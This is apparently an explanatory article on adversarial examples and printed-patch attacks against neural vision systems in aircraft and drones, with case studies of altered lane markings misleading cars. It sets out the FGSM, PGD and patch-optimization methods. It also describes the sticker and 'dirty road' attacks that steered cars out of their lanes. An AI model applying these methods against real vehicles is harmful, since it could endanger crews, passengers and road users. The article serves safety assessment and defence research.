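# Adversarial examples and physical attacks on learned aircraft vision models

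## How do aircraft use camera networks, and what counts as an attack on them?

Learned aircraft vision models are neural networks that turn camera images into information for guiding an aircraft, such as where the runway is, how far the nosewheel is from the taxiway centerline, or whether another aircraft is approaching. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from numerical parameters, often millions, that training fits to example images. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a trained network give a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013 for networks that classify photographs, using changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) describe how other researchers have since reproduced it in front of real cameras with stickers, printed patches and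 altered lighting.

Manufacturers want cameras because they work without equipment on the ground. An instrument landing system guides aircraft by radio from antennas beside the runway, and many airports don't have one. Satellite navigation works almost everywhere, but jamming can block it. FlightGlobal (2025) reports that Jonathan Rigaud, who heads Airbus's Optimate automation project, considers GPS too weak in "robustness and integrity" for automatic movement around an airport.

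### Four functions, from image to motion

In runway detection, a forward-facing camera records the approach and a network marks the runway in each image, often by its corners, which serve as keypoints (image points with known real-world locations). A geometric calculation then uses where the network placed the corners to find the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway. The flight computer compares that pose with the intended glide path, and the autopilot or the pilot corrects the difference. Airbus flew such a system in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL), which ended in 2020 after more than 500 test flights. AviTrader reported that about 450 of these only gathered video and six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each. The function is still research. Airbus (2026) describes its current landing application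 as "far from commercial certification" and intends it as an additional, independent source of position.

Centerline tracking does a similar job on the ground. The network reads an image of the pavement ahead and outputs the cross-track error, the sideways distance from the centerline, usually together with the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. TaxiNet, a research network, works this way. A controller converts the two numbers into a steering command, the aircraft turns, and the camera records a slightly different scene. This is a closed loop, in which each output changes the next input, so the loop can correct an error or compound it. Airbus tested taxi assistance at Toulouse in its DragonFly project, with audio alerts for obstacles, assisted speed control and guidance from an airport map, as O'Connor reported in *Airbus Tests Pilot Assistance Technologies*. Its Optimate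 project used an electric truck with a full A350 cockpit. FlightGlobal reported that the truck completed more than 150 hours of testing and taxied automatically across the airfield, and that ground tests with a real A350 in airport traffic followed in March 2025. The truck combined its cameras with lidar (laser ranging), radar and GPS, so these trials provide little evidence of how a camera would perform alone. Airbus planned A350 flight tests for early 2026, and in June 2026 it still described the complete gate-to-gate flight as a future step.

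The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorized Aperture, a video-processing unit that Universal Avionics designed for uses including taxi guidance and traffic awareness, according to AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture*. Such an authorization does not by itself permit a learned function to steer an aircraft.

Intruder detection looks for other aircraft that may come too close. It is the first half of detect and avoid; the second is maneuvering to keep clear of them. The network draws a box around each suspected aircraft, and tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame. An object on a collision course holds a nearly constant bearing while it grows in the image, so the system can use the track to decide when to warn the pilot or turn the aircraft. The camera matters most for gliders, birds and other traffic that doesn't broadcast its position.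 PilotEye, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed with the US avionics maker Avidyne, is the product nearest to the market. It alerts the pilot, and its makers plan to connect it to an autopilot eventually, according to Aerospace Testing International. *Daedalean PilotEye*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA in the second half of 2025, reported that PilotEye had passed two of four certification audits and that regulators had yet to certify any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. The drone manufacturer Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and said that development of civil pilot assistance was continuing.

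Drones use camera networks for two jobs, target tracking and navigation. In target tracking, the network outputs a box around a chosen person or vehicle, and the controller turns the drone to keep the box centered and moves it forward or back to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the controller treats the target as receding and flies the drone toward it. Consumer drones have offered follow modes like this, such as DJI's ActiveTrack, since the mid-2010s, so tracking is the only one of the two jobs in wide everyday use. In navigation, software works out the drone's own position by matching the view below against a map or by measuring how the scene shifts between frames. This is still uncommon. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) found in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints.

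Camera navigation has also been tested on larger aircraft. Daedalean's chief executive told Vertical that a Bell OH-58 helicopter had flown a 70-nautical-mile circuit with no satellite signal, fixing its position from terrain features alone, and had finished with optical landing guidance. Inertial and other sensors can also keep an aircraft navigating when it loses the signal, so a "GPS-denied" flight did not necessarily rely on cameras. For example, AirPro News' *Volatus Aerospace V-Cortex Completes GPS-Denied Flight Test* (2026) reports that Volatus Aerospace completed such a test with the default onboard sensors, a description that does not establish that the aircraft navigated by camera.

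The rules are at a similar stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. It had not yet responded to them by September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

### How small changes add up

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel brightnesses, f for the network and y for the correct answer. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a change to the pixels, that solves this problem:

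maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 is less than eight of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

The definition of a successful attack depends on the task. An attack on a network that names objects succeeds if it changes the name, and an attack on a detector succeeds if it makes a box disappear or appear in the wrong place. A network that outputs a distance always has some error, so researchers must choose a tolerance, and a result is hard to interpret without it. They also distinguish untargeted attacks, in which any wrong output counts, from targeted attacks, which must produce a particular one. The distinction matters in flight because monitoring software can easily reject position estimates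 that jump from frame to frame, whereas a steady offset of two meters to the left looks like ordinary crosswind drift and prompts a steering correction.

Nobody can try every possible δ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a shortcut through the gradient, ∇ₓL, which lists for each pixel how quickly the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Training relies on almost the same calculation, except that training holds the image fixed and adjusts the parameters. FGSM holds the parameters fixed and moves every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

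δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

A toy example shows why this works. Suppose a network estimates cross-track error by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel brightnesses by a weight and adding the results. Half the weights are +0.01 meters and half are −0.01 meters. Let ε be 0.01, one percent of the brightness range. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight by ε raises the estimate by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 meters, a tenth of a millimeter. Darkening a pixel with a negative weight by ε raises it by the same amount. Changing all 10,000 pixels this way raises the estimate by 1 meter, and a person comparing the two images would struggle to find a difference.

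Random noise of the same strength moves the estimate far less. If each pixel goes up or down by one percent at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01 meters. The attack moves the estimate a hundred times as far. In this example the ratio equals the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size. A network's tolerance of sensor noise is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand an attack.

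Real networks are not linear. Over a small enough change they behave almost as if they were, with the gradient in place of the weights, but a full step of ε can overshoot the region where that holds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

The projection, Proj, brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid brightness range back within those limits. In digital tests on general vision models, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues put typical success rates at 65–85% for FGSM and 90–99% for PGD, both with ε up to 0.03. These figures do not come from aircraft networks and should not be used as estimates for them. PGD has become the usual benchmark attack. It also generates the attacked images used in adversarial training, in which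 a network learns to resist such images by training on them. When a PGD attack fails, a better search might still find a perturbation that works.

### What changes in front of a real lens

An attacker who wants to use δ exactly as computed has to control every pixel. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, call such attacks digital and consider them usually infeasible in real settings. The common alternative is the adversarial patch, a visible printed or displayed pattern, confined to one area of the scene, that an attacker has optimized to mislead a network. In symbols, with m for a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and q for the pattern:

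x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ q

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The limit ε no longer applies, so pixels inside the patch can take any color, while those outside it stay the same. This makes the attack visible, but the attacker can print the patch.

A pattern computed for one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. An aircraft views the pattern from changing distances and angles, in whatever light the day brings, through a lens that blurs it. Printers cannot reproduce every color on a screen. The attacker cannot rearrange the background either. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which optimizes the pattern for its average effect across many simulated views:

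choose q to maximize the average of L(f(A(q, x, l, t)), y) over images x, locations l and transformations t

Here A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the pattern and pastes the result into image x at location l. In each round, the attacker's software draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient of the loss for each, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps on average. The average can also include changes in brightness, blur and printed color.

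Optimizing a patch for average performance across many conditions can make it less effective in any particular one. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, varied the conditions under which they optimized and then tested patches digitally. Patches optimized for a wide range of rotations suffered from what they call a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none" problem. The size of the patch in the image mattered more than any other factor they examined. An average success rate can also hide the conditions in which a patch works. A patch that succeeds at every distance under 50 meters and at none beyond may score well, yet be useless against an aircraft that has to decide at two kilometers.

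Researchers have disagreed about whether physical attacks work from changing viewpoints since the first experiments on road signs. Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that altered stop signs misled a network only from some distances and angles, and did not consistently fool object detectors. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues answer that those experiments used a simple setting and that later methods work despite changes of viewpoint. Both sides were discussing cars, and a car approaches a sign over a much shorter range of distances than an aircraft covers on approach.

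The pinhole formula puts numbers on the effect of distance:

image size in pixels = focal length in pixels × object size / distance

It follows from similar triangles, because the ratio of the object's size to its distance from the lens equals the ratio of the image's size to the focal length. The focal length in pixels is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. If software shrinks the image to half its width before the network receives it, the focal length in pixels also halves.

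Aerospace Testing International gives PilotEye's detection range for a Cessna 172 as two miles, or 3.2 kilometers. If the camera had a focal length of 3,000 pixels, an invented but plausible value, the Cessna's 11-meter wingspan would cover 3,000 × 11 / 3,200, or about ten pixels, at that range. A one-meter pattern on the plane's side would cover slightly less than one pixel, so any design on it would blend into a single color. The same pattern would span 300 pixels if it were ten meters from a drone with the same camera. Setting aside how robust the networks are, the geometry favors attacks on drones that follow nearby targets.

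The same formula converts pixel errors to meters. At three kilometers, one pixel on this camera corresponds to one meter across the line of sight, so a network that misplaces a runway edge by five pixels is off by five meters. Markings that lie flat on the ground look even smaller because of foreshortening. On a typical three-degree approach, a marking's length along the runway appears at about one-twentieth of its true value, because the sine of three degrees is 0.052. A marking 20 meters long takes up about as much height in the image as an upright board one meter tall.

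### Who the attacker is

A threat model states what researchers assume about an attacker. Drenkow and colleagues list the usual questions: can the attacker influence the training data, does the attacker have the network's parameters, and does the attacker want a specific output or just a wrong one? As an example of the first, their group trained an object detector to label a person shown with a printed bull's-eye as "teddy bear", while its other outputs stayed correct. This kind of attack, called a backdoor, requires access to the network before anyone installs it. Adversarial examples and patches work on a finished network, so they don't require that access.

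A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute exact gradients. Without this access, a black-box attacker has two main options, which are to submit many images and learn from the outputs, or to train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the result transfers. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list digital success rates of 85–95% at ε up to 0.05 for Square Attack, a query method, not far below those for PGD. In the same review, they report that FGSM perturbations transfer poorly and PGD perturbations moderately well.

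Secrecy only partly protects an aircraft manufacturer, because anyone who can buy the unit can submit images to it. According to AOPA, Daedalean also fixes its networks before installation, so the same input always gives the same output. Regulators want that predictability, but it also means that a pattern that works against one unit should work against every unit with the same software until the next update. Designers can therefore reasonably use white-box tests, even though few real attackers would start out knowing the network's parameters.

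An attacker's access matters as much as their knowledge. To attack the scene, they need somewhere to put a pattern or aim a light, such as a taxiway, a rooftop, the side of another aircraft or a jacket. To attack the image data, they need a way into the aircraft through the camera link, the processor or a software update. Someone who can rewrite the video has no reason to keep their changes within a limit of ε and could replace the whole picture, so this is mainly a problem for conventional cybersecurity. Experiments that perturb every pixel are therefore more useful for measuring a network's sensitivity than for predicting what an attacker would do. How far their results apply to physical attacks is a separate empirical question.

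Natural corruption is the degradation of images by fog, rain, glare, shadow or sensor noise, with no attacker involved. AOPA reports that PilotEye performs worse as visibility falls, which is why Daedalean is working on adding infrared cameras. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists weather and glare alongside patches that hide aircraft as threats to the same cameras. Natural corruption and attacks call for different evidence, because an engineer can estimate how often fog occurs at an airport and test on a representative sample, but an attacker's choice of pattern has no natural frequency to sample from. Natural corruption can also exceed the perturbations that an ε-limited test covers, since thick fog can change most pixels by far more than 0.03.

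## Can a runway detector be made to miss or misplace a runway?

Camera landing systems usually work in three stages. They find the runway, mark its corners and then calculate the aircraft's pose. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that follows Daedalean's. An object detector draws a box around the runway, software crops the image to that box, and a second network marks the corners inside it.

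Cropping helps because a distant runway fills very little of the frame. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues used cropping to raise their corner network's accuracy score from 88 to 95 percent in a digital test on rendered images. But cropping also makes the later stages depend on the first, because the corner network receives nothing from outside the box. The system finds the runway once and then searches only near its last position. When the researchers moved the starting box 75 pixels off the runway, tracking barely suffered, but at 150 pixels the tracking success score fell from 80 to 31 percent.

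The pose calculation is called perspective-n-point, or PnP. It needs the surveyed position of each corner, ξₖ, and the pixel position ŷₖ where the network placed that corner. For any candidate pose β, the camera formula gives the pixels where the corners ought to appear, proj(ξₖ | β). The solver adjusts β until these match the network's corners as closely as possible:

minimize over β: Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − proj(ξₖ | β)‖²

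Four corners supply eight image coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The two extra coordinates allow some checking for a misplaced corner. Three corners leave no extra coordinates, and two are too few for a unique solution. Corners go out of view on ordinary landings because the near ones leave the frame as the aircraft approaches. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) used real Airbus approach images for training. On average, 3.4 of the four corners were visible in these images, compared with 4.7 of the five runway lines, so their network outputs lines as well as corners. They measured the network's accuracy in the image but did not test whether the lines improve the pose estimate.

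### Three ways to fail

The detector may find no runway because its confidence stays below the reporting threshold or too few corners appear. This interrupts the approach, but software can detect the failure immediately and hand over to the pilot or another navigation source.

A false runway is harder to catch. The detector may place its box on a road, a taxiway or the wrong runway. Parallel runways make choosing the wrong one a routine problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues found that airports with parallel runways supply 64 percent of the images in LARD 2.0, a public collection of approach images. They had to add a colored block to the corner of each such image to tell the network whether to mark the left, right or center runway. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to report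 a runway only when the aircraft was lined up with it within set limits. In digital tests, it also reported more than half of the 8,178 runways just outside those limits.

In the remaining case, the system finds the right runway but gets its position wrong. Every stage produces a plausible output, so nothing obvious prompts a handover.

### How one pixel becomes 67 meters

Take the illustrative camera from the previous section, with a focal length f of 3,000 pixels. (Ferreira and colleagues calculated about 3,400 to 3,500 for the images in the original LARD collection.) A runway of width W = 45 meters at distance D = 3,000 meters has this width in the image:

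w = fW / D = 3,000 × 45 / 3,000 = 45 pixels

Turning the formula round gives the distance, D = fW / w. If the network makes the runway 44 pixels wide, the estimate becomes 135,000 / 44 = 3,068 meters. At 46 pixels it becomes 2,935 meters. For small errors, differentiating gives the general rule:

ΔD ≈ −(D / w) Δw = −(D² / fW) Δw

A one-pixel error in the runway's width in the image therefore shifts the distance estimate by about 67 meters at three kilometers. The error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 267 meters at six kilometers and 7 meters at one kilometer. A one-pixel sideways shift moves the estimated position by only a meter at three kilometers, so errors along the approach are larger by the ratio D / W, here 67 to 1.

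A distance error also affects height if the autopilot uses distance to calculate how high the aircraft should be. On a three-degree approach, overestimating the distance by 67 meters raises the commanded height by 67 × tan 3°, or 3.5 meters.

A full PnP solver uses all the corners and estimates orientation at the same time, so its errors do not follow this formula exactly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2025 paper on monitoring such systems, warns that the solution becomes sensitive to small corner errors at low altitude. Valentin and colleagues report that corner errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of meters, mostly along the approach. Their own network had a median corner error of 1.9 pixels on LARD 2.0, but a minority of images with much larger errors raised the mean to 4.4.

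Ferreira and colleagues measured the effect digitally on four sets of about 30 rendered images. When they gave the solver the true corners, the mean distance error was between 0.03 and 0.07 nautical miles (roughly 55 to 130 meters). When they used corners from the network that scored 95 percent for accuracy, the error was between 0.25 and 0.52 nautical miles (roughly 460 to 960 meters).

The usual measure of detection, average precision (AP), hides errors of this size. It combines the share of runways found with the share of reported boxes that are correct. A box counts as correct if its area of overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a threshold. The common version averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A box that lies inside the true box and has the right height, but is 30 pixels wide instead of 45, has a ratio of 0.67. It passes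 at the loosest threshold, yet its width implies a distance of 4,500 meters instead of 3,000. Even a box that just passes at 0.95 could imply an error of 158 meters. The corner network is meant to refine these boxes, but the detector's AP is a weak guide to the accuracy of the final position.

### What darkness, distance and unfamiliar images do

Most public evidence on runway detectors comes from LARD, the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). Its training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, generated from Google Earth. The initial test set had 2,221 more synthetic images and 103 frames from videos of real landings; later versions have more than 1,800 real frames. The main task is to detect a single, fully visible runway in clear daylight.

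*YOLO-RWY* (2024) describes a detector based on YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, and trained only on LARD's synthetic images. In digital tests, its average precision was 0.760 on synthetic images, 0.611 on ordinary real images and 0.413 on difficult real ones. The first drop mostly reflects the change from rendered scenes to real cameras. The second comes closer to measuring the effect of natural corruption, although the difficult images differ from the ordinary ones in several ways.

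Resolution explains part of the shortfall. Doubling the width and height of the images given to the same trained network raised AP from 0.611 to 0.744 on the ordinary real images and from 0.413 to 0.517 on the difficult ones. Additional training that included real images also raised the score on the difficult images, to 0.579. The model dates from 2024, and later work has concentrated on broadening the training data.

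LARD 2.0 is the main example of a runway detection dataset, with around 110,000 images of 260 airports from three mapping services and two flight simulators. A detector trained on it reached an average precision of 0.967 at the loosest box-overlap threshold but 0.697 averaged over all ten thresholds, which means it found nearly all the runways but drew loose boxes around many of them. Detectors trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other sources, so success in one simulator is weak evidence of success elsewhere.

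Image size limits what any network can do with these pictures. In a typical LARD 2.0 scenario, the image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of about 890 pixels. At six kilometers, a 45-meter runway is then less than seven pixels wide, and a one-pixel difference in its width corresponds to a difference of about 900 meters in distance.

The collection still covers only fair weather. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real images of the same eight airports by day and by night. A detector trained on 1,000 real daytime images scored 58.6 out of 100 by day and 15.2 at night. It drew no box in the paper's example night image. Detectors whose training included synthetic night images scored 42 to 44 at night, although none had trained on real night images.

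Darkness alone can therefore make a detector miss a runway. A manufacturer could handle this case by restricting the system to daylight, or by training it for night use and testing it on real night approaches. The drop in score reflects a gap in the training data and doesn't measure how well the detector resists attack.

### Searching for the worst case

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, traced errors from the detector through to PnP. They digitally rotated 100 images from LARD 2.0 to simulate aircraft roll and, in some tests, also changed the contrast. They searched for the changes that produced the largest position error.

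Projected gradient descent did poorly at finding the worst combination. It often led to one that was worse than its neighbors but far from the worst overall, and picking combinations at random worked at least as well. The most effective method divided the permitted range into regions and kept subdividing those that could still contain the worst case. With roll limited to ±10 degrees and contrast to between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, two seconds of searching per image with this method raised the median error past 1,000 meters. The gradient method leveled off at about 500 meters, so relying on it would have made the system seem much safer than it was.

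The 1,000-meter failure rate mixes missed runways with misplaced ones, because the researchers recorded an error of 5,000 meters whenever the network missed the runway or returned fewer than four corners. The system was also inaccurate without an attack. In a separate check on 1,000 unaltered images, the median error was about 201 meters, compared with 70 meters with the true corners.

Within about 2,600 meters of the runway, allowing around 15 degrees of roll was enough to make nine in ten images fail, while at longer range it took about 30 degrees. LARD 2.0's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend a system to work, permits only 10 degrees of roll in the last 2,500 meters. This excludes the 15-degree result but includes the 10-degree test with altered contrast. Nobody on the ground can choose an aircraft's roll angle, so these results describe a weakness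 that turbulence or a steep turn might expose, rather than an attack.

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) let the error steer an aircraft, which none of these tests did, though only in simulation at the University of Michigan. Falsification means searching for conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. In X-Plane, a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron 58 landed at Ann Arbor with no wind. A YOLO network found the runway, image matching located its corners, and PnP used the corners to supply the aircraft's pose to the flight controller over the last 800 meters. Newer systems generally use a network to locate the corners too.

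The team wrote five requirements for the final approach, covering forward speed, sideways speed, vertical speed, distance from the centerline and height relative to the glide path. They first ran the controller on the simulator's true values and added noise to one quantity at a time, increasing it until a requirement failed. The controller met all five requirements with noise of up to 6.5 meters in sideways position, 15 percent in distance or 16 percent in height. More noise in sideways position made it fail the sideways-speed requirement, and more noise in distance or height made it fail the vertical-speed requirement. The team tried only five samples at each noise level, so the true limits may be lower.

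When the controller used camera estimates, the aircraft met every requirement if it started on the glide path. The average camera error was 4.4 meters in distance and 0.3 meters sideways, well within the limits. The team then started the aircraft up to 10 meters to the side of the path, or above or below it. The controller could recover from sideways offsets of between −6 and +7 meters using true values, but only between −4 and +6 meters using the camera. Large sideways offsets again caused the aircraft to break the sideways-speed requirement, and large vertical offsets caused it to break the vertical-speed requirement. In some runs, the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the image and the vision system stopped giving usable estimates, a compounding of errors that tests on single images cannot reproduce.

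The requirements would not catch every dangerous error. The centerline limit narrows as the aircraft approaches, but at the runway threshold it still allows an error of about 106 meters to either side, which is well off the pavement. A camera that placed the runway a constant 30 meters to the left could guide the aircraft to a landing on the grass while staying within the limit. The study is weak evidence about steady errors like this, which an attacker would probably want, though it is good evidence about unsteady ones.

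Few tools exist for repeating such work over a whole approach. *PASS* (2026) presents a new simulator for this purpose and describes existing resources as inadequate for linking runway perception with navigation and with checks on the reliability of the perception output.

### Printed patterns and altered markings

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a physical experiment in which a printed patch or altered marking misled a runway detector. The nearest work on physical patches, such as *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), is about detecting vehicles from the air. Researchers have attacked runway images digitally, for example in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), which uses LARD.

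Digital attacks like these measure a network's sensitivity. Reproducing their effect with an object at an airport would be difficult because an approaching aircraft sees the runway from far away and at a shallow angle. On a three-degree approach, a pattern covering the full 45-meter width of a runway and 45 meters of its length would appear to the illustrative camera at three kilometers as a strip 45 pixels wide and just over two pixels high. At one kilometer the strip would measure 135 by 7 pixels, but each pixel of width error would then shift the distance estimate by only 7 meters, much less than at three kilometers.

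This argument applies to patterns laid flat on the runway and meant to shift its detected corners. It does not rule out attacks that use an upright board beside the runway, misleading lights at night, or a surface elsewhere that resembles a runway, which would need their own tests.

Some evidence suggests that runway markings influence these networks. Valentin and colleagues broke their network's internal signals into 512 components. Some appeared equally often in all four of their image sources, while others were tied to one source's visual style. The first group carried about 82 percent of the weight in the final calculation, and the components they inspected from this group responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon. Changing the markings would therefore probably affect the output, but the analysis does not show by how much or in which direction.

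Airports also change markings for legitimate reasons. A displaced threshold lies some way along the pavement, often because of obstacles under the approach, and aircraft must not touch down before it. Suppose the threshold is 300 meters from the start of the pavement, and a network wrongly marks the near corners at the start. A distance estimate based on the runway's width would underestimate the aircraft's distance to the threshold by 300 meters, and the controller would command a height 300 × tan 3°, or 16 meters, too low. The software might detect the error if it compares the distance between the near and far corners with the runway's known length.

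The survey data can also be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues found that corner positions in an open airport database were typically off by a few meters, and sometimes by more where crews had repainted the markings. PnP treats those positions as exact, so the pose would be wrong even with a perfect network.

Crews mark a closed runway with large crosses, but its edges and old markings may remain. LARD 2.0 has only one category, "runway", so a detector trained on it could box a closed runway and be correct by the standards of its training. Both versions of LARD also require the standard row of threshold stripes, and Bougacha and colleagues discarded images in which important markings were missing or badly degraded. High scores on these datasets therefore provide little evidence of how well a detector handles runways with unusual markings.

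Testing a detector on closed runways and displaced thresholds would be cheaper than staging an attack and would matter for everyday safety. A failure would reveal a fault that an attacker might exploit, but it would not show whether the attacker could control the size or direction of the error. Passing would be weaker evidence that the detector can resist an attack, because airports design their markings to be clear to pilots, while an attacker would look for markings that confuse the detector.

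## What did altered lane markings do to driver-assistance systems in cars?

Researchers have tested how real cars respond to altered lane markings, but apparently nobody has run a similar test with a landing aircraft. Lane-keeping in a car works much like centerline tracking on a taxiway. A network finds the painted lines, software plans a path midway between them, and a controller steers along it. Most of the systems tested are Level 2, which means they steer and control speed while a driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

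### Stickers in front of a Tesla

The best-known experiment is Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), which tested a Model S 75 running software from 2018. The car's neural network estimated how likely each part of the image was to be a lane line. Other software joined the likely points into lines, discarded implausible lines and passed the rest to the steering controller.

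The team first tried to stop the system from detecting a real lane line. In digital tests, heavy noise over the left line removed it from the output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches around a line on a real road also removed it from the car's display, but the team thought even the smallest effective patches would alert a driver. They concluded that the detector was robust to this attack and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered lines.

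A detector that can reconstruct a lane line from fragments might also detect a line that isn't there. The team placed small stickers on the pavement of an intersection with no lane lines and let the car cross using Autosteer, Tesla's automatic steering mode. The detector joined the stickers into a continuation of the car's right-hand line. The car followed them to the left, treated the left edge of its proper lane as the right edge, and entered the oncoming lane.

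The team had broken into the car's computer to study the network, but the sticker attack did not require that access. They reported no speed, number of trials or success rate for the lane experiments, so their account shows that a real car could fail this way but not how often. In a follow-up summarized by Ju (2024), Jing and colleagues, some from the same lab, attributed the failure to the detector's oversensitivity to faint stickers.

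Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply alongside the findings. Tesla called the lane demonstration "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. That argument holds only if drivers can react before the car leaves its lane. Bloomberg (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the findings "solid work".

### A patch designed for a moving car

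*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, describes a white-box attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. To count as a success, the attack had to move the car 0.735 meters sideways on a highway, or 0.285 meters on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. The highway distance is the gap on either side of a car 2.13 meters wide centered in a 3.6-meter lane.

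The attack used an adversarial patch that looked like a dirty road repair and left the real lane lines visible. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 miles per hour, an error in one image moves the car at most 0.3 millimeters sideways before the next image arrives. The patch therefore has to mislead the network in many consecutive images, even as the car's turning changes the view.

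To handle this closed loop, the researchers simulated the car's motion as they optimized the patch. Their software pasted the patch into a recorded road image, calculated the steering command, moved the simulated car and shifted the next image to match. They could not easily compute gradients through the steering controller, so they targeted the path it would follow. Without a term that keeps the patch inconspicuous, the objective for an attack to the left is:

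maximize Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d)

Here ρₜ is the planned path in image t, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope at point d ahead of the car. A steeper slope to the left makes the car steer more to the left.

The attack succeeded in 97.5 to 100 percent of 80 digital scenarios built from real driving footage, depending on how faint the pattern was. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, so the car would have left its lane about 1.6 seconds before an average driver reacted to the first wrong movement. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would take over driving on seeing even the most visible version of the patch.

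Accounting for the car's motion made a large difference. With patches 12 meters long, the method that did so succeeded in 66 percent of scenarios, while a patch optimized for many random views of a single image never succeeded and a plain white line succeeded in 2.5 percent. At 36 meters, the rates were 100, 50 and 54 percent, respectively. The weak result for short white lines suggests that Keen Lab's stickers worked partly because the intersection had no real lines for the system to follow instead.

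The team tested the physical steps separately in the laboratory by placing a real OpenPilot camera in front of a road and patch printed at one-twelfth scale. The system commanded 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. Under 12 lighting levels, the patch produced 20 to 24 degrees of steering. The camera did not move along the road, so the test checked printing and image capture but not the closed loop.

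In closed-loop tests in a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions on each of two roads. The researchers also drove a real Toyota Camry at 28 miles per hour, with no patch on the road, and fed the false lane output directly into OpenPilot. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

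The Camry's other safety features did not help. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detector as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never engaged. The team did not drive a car over a printed patch or test any other manufacturer's system, so the results are strong evidence about that version of OpenPilot but weaker evidence about cars in general.

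### Black lines and networks that steer directly

Some driving networks convert an image straight into a steering command, with no separate lane detector. In 2019, Boloor, He and colleagues attacked two such networks in the CARLA driving simulator by painting black lines on the virtual road (*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*). One network had learned by imitating human drivers, the other by trial and error. The researchers varied the position, angle and spacing of one or two lines and added up the steering commands given while the lines were in view.

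Right turns were more vulnerable than straight roads or left turns. In one right turn, the black lines changed the imitation network's steering from +0.58 (right) to −0.18 (left). The researchers traced the strongest signals inside the network back to the image. These signals came mainly from the yellow center line without the attack, but from the black lines during it, when they resembled the signals that a curb produced in a left turn. The researchers inferred that the network was responding to the lines as if they were a curb, which is plausible but rests on one case study.

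Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, then used a more efficient search to find lines that made the simulated car follow a chosen path.

### Why detection accuracy can mislead

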